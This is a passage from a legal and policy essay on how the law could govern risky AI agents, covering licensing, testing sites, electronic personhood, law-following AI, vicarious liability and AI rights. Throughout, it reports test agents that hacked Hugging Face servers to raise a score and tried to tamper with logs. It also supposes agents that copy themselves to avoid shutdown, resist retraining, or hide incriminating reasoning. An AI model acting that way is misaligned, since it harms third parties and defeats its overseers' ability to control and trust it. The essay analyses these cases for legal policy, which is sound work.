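| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence | Stage | Power to stop the work |
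|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer's agency | The agency certifies, but the developer may sell without a certificate | Source code and tests by both sides | Before sale | None, but strict liability without a certificate |
| Cohen and colleagues | Regulators applying a ban | Reports on planned systems and resources | Before training | Ban on building and control of resources |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, subject to the courts | Its own assessment | Before training and before release | Court order |
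| Risk Evaluation Act (pending) | The developer, once it takes part | Federal tests with no pass mark | Before release | Ban on release and daily fines for refusing to take part |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer | An audit, if it wants one | Any | None |
| June order and September accord | The developer | Federal review and outside audits, by agreement | Training to release | None |
| Compulsory safety case | A regulator | The developer's argument and evidence | Whichever the law chooses | Refusing or withdrawing permission |

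### What a test could show

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha and ten co-authors, examined four popular regulatory proposals, including licensing, and argued that governments lacked both the agreed technical standards and the staff to make them work. Any licensing authority needs something to measure, and there is still no accepted test of whether people can control a system.

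Rare failures make this worse. Anthropic's review of its hacking tests found about one incident in 47,002 runs. Suppose an authority ran 1,000 tests on a model that broke into real systems at that rate:

1,000 ÷ 47,002 ≈ a 2% chance of seeing even one break-in

The model would pass about 98 times out of 100, and the public would take the licence as official confirmation that the model was safe. The authority would need about 141,000 runs, roughly as many as Anthropic reviewed, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in. It would also have to read the logs carefully, since Anthropic didn't notice its own incidents for months. These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way during and after the tests. Cohen and colleagues think a sufficiently capable agent would not.

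One reply is to put the burden on the developer and refuse a licence to any system that nobody can evaluate. This is consistent, but for the most capable agents it would amount to the ban that Cohen and colleagues want, and legislators should understand that before adopting it. A more modest option is for the authority to license what an agent can access, much as British law authorises a car for particular roads. That would help less with a general-purpose agent that needs access to almost everything.

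### Capture by the largest companies

Guha and his co-authors also warned that licensing could protect established companies from competition. A large developer can afford a department to deal with the regulator, but a new rival may not be able to. This is one reason people were suspicious when Altman asked for licences. Setting the threshold at 10^26 training calculations partly addresses this concern, because only companies that can already spend huge sums on training would need a licence.

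Capture can also happen inside the agency. Few people understand frontier models, and many of them work for the companies that make them. The American aviation regulator faced a similar shortage and let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. California's SB 813 requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. It also lets auditors take payment from the company they are assessing, provided the amount doesn't depend on the result. An auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The state could weaken that incentive by charging every large developer a fee and choosing the auditors itself.

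### Developers abroad

An American licence can't stop a company from training a model in another country. According to Newsday, Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May because he feared that a policy similar to June's voluntary order could weaken America's technological lead. If strict rules merely moved the work abroad, Americans would face the same danger with less information about it.

The objection that developers can train models abroad is weaker against rules on release. A country can require a licence for any model sold on its territory, wherever the developer trained it, as it does for imported medicines. Licensing gives the country much less control over a foreign model whose weights anyone can download, and none over an agent that attacks its companies from a server abroad.

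Controls on resources can slow developers outside a government's authority, which is a point in favour of the plan Cohen and colleagues proposed. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones, so a group of governments that controlled the supply could slow a foreign developer. The governments would first have to agree, and the controls would become less effective as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

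### When the test is the dangerous stage

A licence required only before release would not have prevented the harm in July, which came from a test. The Risk Evaluation Act has this gap because it defines deployment as giving someone access to a system outside the developer's custody. The Act would have required OpenAI to take part in the federal programme, but would not have let the department halt a test on OpenAI's own computers.

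Such a licence could add to the danger, because an authority that wanted to know a model's full capabilities would have to ask for tests with the filters off. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the programme's own testers would have to attack models as skilfully as sophisticated criminals, so a model could also escape from a government laboratory.

Scherer anticipated part of this by proposing that his agency write rules for testing before certification. A developer that followed them would be exempt from strict liability. The rules might forbid testing on networked computers or on systems able to manipulate physical objects. A complete ban on networks would prevent hacking tests, which need something to attack, but a developer can build a small network with no outside connection. If an agent escaped anyway, the exemption would leave its victim with only an ordinary negligence claim, and it seems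 wrong for liability to be weaker at the most dangerous stage.

A better arrangement would be to license the testing site and keep strict liability for escapes. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs must already register with the federal government and accept inspections. Inspectors of AI testing sites could check whether any route led to the internet and who was reading the agents' messages, without judging whether the model was controllable. There may be no site secure enough for a sufficiently capable agent, and Cohen and colleagues would say this is why nobody should build one. The July agents were not that capable. If OpenAI's licence had required staff to halt the run whenever agents moved through the network without permission, the test would have stopped on 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

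## Proposals to place legal duties on the AI system itself

Licensing, insurance and damages all put pressure on the people and companies behind an AI system, but some proposals would also apply the law to the system itself. One would make it a legal person that could own money and defend a lawsuit. Another would give it duties but no rights, so that a court could decide whether the system had broken the law. A more limited proposal would treat the system's wrongs like an employee's and make the company pay for them.

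### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm that robots cause. Most were conventional, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, but the last was to make at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* distinguishes two sorts of legal person. The law recognises human beings as persons because of what they are, while a company is a person only because the law created it. Supporters of electronic personality envisaged something like a company's legal status for robots. Each robot would have its own fund, and its victims would claim against that fund.

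In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics sent the European Commission an open letter opposing electronic personality for robots. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do and was too influenced by science fiction. They also argued that no existing kind of legal personality would fit. Giving robots the status of a human being would give them human rights, and a company's status assumes that people direct the company. The Commission never proposed electronic personality, and in October 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality.

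The most practical objection, made by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in a 2017 article, was that makers would use electronic persons to shed liability. Suppose Norwell's storage agent were a legal person with £5,000 to its name when it deleted £200,000 worth of Castle Joinery's records. Castle sues the agent, wins and collects £5,000. Norwell and the developer can then say that the responsible party has already paid. Punishing the agent would achieve nothing, since it has no liberty to lose and a fine probably wouldn't deter it.

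Similarly, the International Tin Council, a legal person that a group of states created to steady the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords held in 1989 that only the council was liable for its debts.

A legislature could prevent this by requiring every electronic person to have a large fund or an insurance policy. But the money would then be what protects the victim, and the legislature could simply require the developer or deployer to provide it.

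Some American states have ruled out legal personality for AI. *Operational Agency* cites a 2022 Idaho law, under which AI "shall not be granted personhood", and a similar 2024 Utah law. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Idaho's law also covers animals and the natural environment, so concern about software was only part of the reason for it. These laws stop a company in those states from presenting its software as a separate defendant, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

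An AI system may be able to control an ordinary company, which is a legal person, even if the system is not one itself. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that makes it follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. However, under the uniform law that many states have adopted, a company normally dissolves after 90 days without members.

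### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes making an AI agent a "legal actor", a narrower status than legal personality. The law would attribute actions to the agent and impose duties on it, even if it had no rights. The law already separates rights from duties, since a baby has rights but no duties. Slavery is the historical example of duties without rights, which the paper acknowledges and rejects as a model. The paper bases its case for imposing duties on what AI agents are able to do. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

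O'Keefe and colleagues worry mainly about what they call an AI henchman, an agent that serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever it expects to get away with it. A law-following agent would refuse to break the law. Older proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but current models can read statutes and court decisions directly. O'Keefe and colleagues would have agents follow the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law first. They leave open exactly which laws an agent should follow, and whether it may sometimes take an action that might be illegal.

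People would bear the consequences when an AI agent broke the law. The law could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, or make companies that deploy lawless agents strictly liable. If such an agent injured someone, a court could treat the developer as negligent without further proof. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that developers might have to pay for purely financial losses when an agent acts unlawfully, which would help a victim like Hugging Face. They want agents to pass a test before they are deployed for government work, because officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits.

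A court in Idaho might have to decide whether imposing duties on an agent amounts to granting it personhood. O'Keefe and colleagues would say it doesn't, because a legal person also has rights.

How a developer would comply is less clear. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that systems trained by deep learning are not conventional code, and that nobody can reduce their behaviour to fixed rules. The July attack supports this objection, because OpenAI had trained its models to follow rules that forbade such hacking. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents won't follow the law by default. A duty to build law-following agents would therefore require developers to solve part of the problem that makes agents dangerous. A regulator testing for compliance would have as much trouble as a licensing authority.

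An AI system that obeyed every law might still cause harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. For instance, many sophisticated agents could learn to get around rules meant to stop people and firms from manipulating financial markets.

### What an agent knew or intended

Hacking law requires intent, and after the July attack there may be no human who had it. If the agent were a legal actor, a court could ask about the agent's state of mind instead. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that courts can't see into human minds either and have to infer what a defendant knew from the evidence. They suggest several kinds of evidence for an agent:

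- the information it received, which a court could presume it knew
- its instructions from the developer and the user
- the reasoning it wrote down as it worked
- studies of the model's internal workings, if the science becomes good enough

A legislature could also define offences for AI agents that do not require proof of the agent's state of mind. An agent would commit such an offence if it did the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest marking these offences with an asterisk to distinguish them from the human crimes.

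The timber merchant whose £400 boards Norwell's purchasing agent bought for £4 would have a stronger case if the agent's own knowledge counted. Under *Quoine*, a log entry in which the agent described the price as obviously wrong might not count unless someone at Norwell had read it in time. Under this approach, the same entry would be strong evidence for the merchant.

But a log's reliability depends on the agent that wrote it. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reached a decision, and the July agents tried to tamper with logs. An agent that expected a court to read its reasoning might also learn to leave out incriminating parts.

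The merchant would still have to connect the agent's knowledge to Norwell. A finding that software knew something or broke a duty does little to help a victim unless someone who can pay is liable for it.

### The nightclub bouncer

Employers aren't currently vicariously liable for what AI agents do, because software can't commit a wrong in law. If an agent could break a legal duty, a court could hold the company liable for the breach without asking whether any manager had been careless. The July attack would then be a much simpler case, because Hugging Face wouldn't need to know who saw the alert of 27 June. Norwell could no longer escape liability by automating a clerk's job.

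Employers aren't liable for everything their employees do, though. Weil explains the limit with a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer breaks a customer's arm by handling him too roughly at the door, because he was doing his job badly, but not if he leaves the door to beat up a romantic rival, because he was pursuing his own purpose.

In July the agents were doing their job badly when they broke into Hugging Face to get the high score OpenAI wanted. Weil concludes that OpenAI would probably be liable if tort law applied to AI systems.

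Suppose instead that an agent in the same test broke into the same servers to store a copy of itself, so that it would survive if OpenAI shut it down. OpenAI had no use for the copy and never asked for one. The damage to Hugging Face might be identical, but the agent would be like the bouncer attacking his rival. Weil says the company probably wouldn't be responsible for misconduct in pursuit of a goal that the model acquired in training and its developers didn't intend.

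So the rule would work for an agent that pursues its task by unlawful means, but not for one that has stopped working for the company. Active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight and may pursue goals that nobody gave it, is mostly the second case. The rule would also let a developer reduce its liability by proving that its model was more dangerous than anyone had realised.

The evidence would often be unclear. An agent that seizes extra computing power might do so for the task, for its own purposes, or for both, and the developer would have most of the records.

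Courts have sometimes been more generous to victims than Weil's example suggests. In *Mattis v Pollock* (2003), a London bouncer who had been in a fight with customers fetched a knife from home, came back and stabbed one of them near the club. The Court of Appeal held the club's owner liable, partly because he had encouraged the bouncer to be violent. But in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who had put the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues online, because he was taking revenge on the company. A case in which a rogue AI agent leaked its developer's data would closely resemble the Morrisons case.

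American courts have a broader test that might help claimants. In *Bushey v United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship opened the valves of a dry dock, flooding and damaging it. He was not serving any government purpose, but the government still had to pay because the court thought damage by returning sailors was a characteristic risk of its activities. Claimants could make a similar argument about AI. The bouncer's rivalry came from his private life, but any goal an agent has of its own came from the company's training, so it is fair to count that goal as a risk of the company's business.

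That seems right, but a court that accepted it would have little need to ask what the agent was trying to do. The company would be liable for almost any wrong its agent committed, much as it would under Weil's proposal for strict liability. The Rhode Island bill he supports would produce that result directly, since under it the agent's reason for acting matters only if the equivalent human wrong depends on the person's reason.

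Legislators would also have to say who the employer is. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a new company with AI agents, gives them initial instructions and then leaves them to work without oversight. The founder chose the task, but the developer shaped how the agents would do it. Employers usually control how their staff work, and here neither the founder nor the developer fully does.

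### Salib and Goldstein's case for rights

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, doubt that legal duties would restrain the most capable AI systems. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that a system that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to fear from punishment. To protect humans, they propose giving such systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

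They have future systems in mind, at least as capable as people at most economically valuable work. They assume that these systems have goals that conflict with human ones, reason strategically and have at least moderate power to act in the world. Under present law a company owns its system and will want to shut down or retrain one with the wrong goals. The system will want to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with invented payoffs:

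| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking brings a side 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of zero if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

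A right not to be shut down arbitrarily might seem to be the answer. In the model it transfers value from humans to an AI system that obeys them. The AI must receive more than 1,000, or it would do better to fight, and humans must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave it alone. If 5,000 is available, humans can hand over 1,500 and keep 3,500. But if a successful attack is worth slightly less, the bargain becomes impossible:

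3,999 − 1,000 = 2,999

Humans might also take the right back later, and the AI would know it.

Trade is different because it can leave both sides better off. Humans might offer computing power and receive a cure for a cancer. Courts could enforce billions of small bargains, but not a mutual promise not to destroy each other, because a breach might leave nobody to sue. Each side would lose all future bargains by attacking. In the table above, attacking a peaceful partner gains 2,000, so peace becomes the better choice once future trade is worth more than that to each side. The AI would also have property that a court could take, so fines might begin to deter it.

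With those numbers, however, each side's best response to an attack is still to attack. Trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace, but each must also believe that the other will do so.

One objection is that AI systems would use their earnings to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights carry risks, but they argue that where the rights make any difference, the expected effect is good. Another objection is that humans would soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that, because of comparative advantage, a system that is better than people at everything may still pay them to do the less valuable work so that it can spend its own time on the rest. This means trade could continue, but not that people would earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after engines arrived, but their work was soon worth less than the cost of keeping them.

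The bigger difficulty is enforcement. Contracts work between people because the state is stronger than either party. An AI system able to defeat humanity wouldn't have to obey a judge, and it would keep trading only while people had something it couldn't take by force, which may not include computing power.

Salib and Goldstein note that companies already have these rights, though they aren't human and pursue their own goals. But a company acts through people whom the law can threaten with punishment, and an AI system with a bank account might have no such people acting for it. Idaho and Utah would also have to change their laws before trying the idea.

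None of this would have mattered in July, when the agents wanted a better test score and had no apparent use for property.

### An agent that nobody owns

Vicarious liability requires an employer, and most of the other routes require at least a developer or user who can be found. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. They suggest treating the agent like a ship. When a shipowner is abroad or hides behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court might similarly seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

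The case is hypothetical. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, describes another invented agent, Lucy, which copies itself to a rented server and has a cryptocurrency wallet that only it controls. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, thinks existing technology would allow this, but says nobody has yet documented such a system. By contrast, California knew whom to sue over the July attack.

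Leibo and colleagues would give such an agent a limited form of legal personality, with whichever rights and duties were useful. The comparison with ships doesn't require legal personality. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* explains that a lawsuit against a ship, or against 422 casks of wine in one American case from 1828, lets the court decide what happens to property when the people with an interest in it are unknown or absent, without making the object a legal person. An AI agent whose owner has died may still have an owner, because property normally passes to heirs or, if there are none, to the state.

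The comparison might fail for software that nobody can own. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the source of cryptocurrency payments. Parts of it were programs that nobody could alter, remove or stop others from using. A federal appeals court held in November 2024 that these programs were not property under the sanctions law, because nobody could own them. Tornado Cash wasn't an AI agent, and the ruling concerned only one set of statutes, but a court asked to seize an ownerless agent would face a similar question about whether the agent was property.

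Treating an agent like a ship would also face a practical problem. A ship under arrest stays in the harbour, but an agent may have copies elsewhere and money that only it can access. Registration would help with agents whose makers are willing to identify themselves, but Lucy wouldn't register. Lopez mentions the Agent Name Service, a project the Linux Foundation launched in November 2026 to help people trace an agent to whoever is behind it.

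An AI agent has to run on somebody's computers. If a court can identify the company that rents out the server, it can order that company to switch the agent off and preserve the records, whether or not the law treats the agent as a person. The victim would get no compensation unless there was money that the court could reach, and the order would not stop copies on servers that nobody had found.
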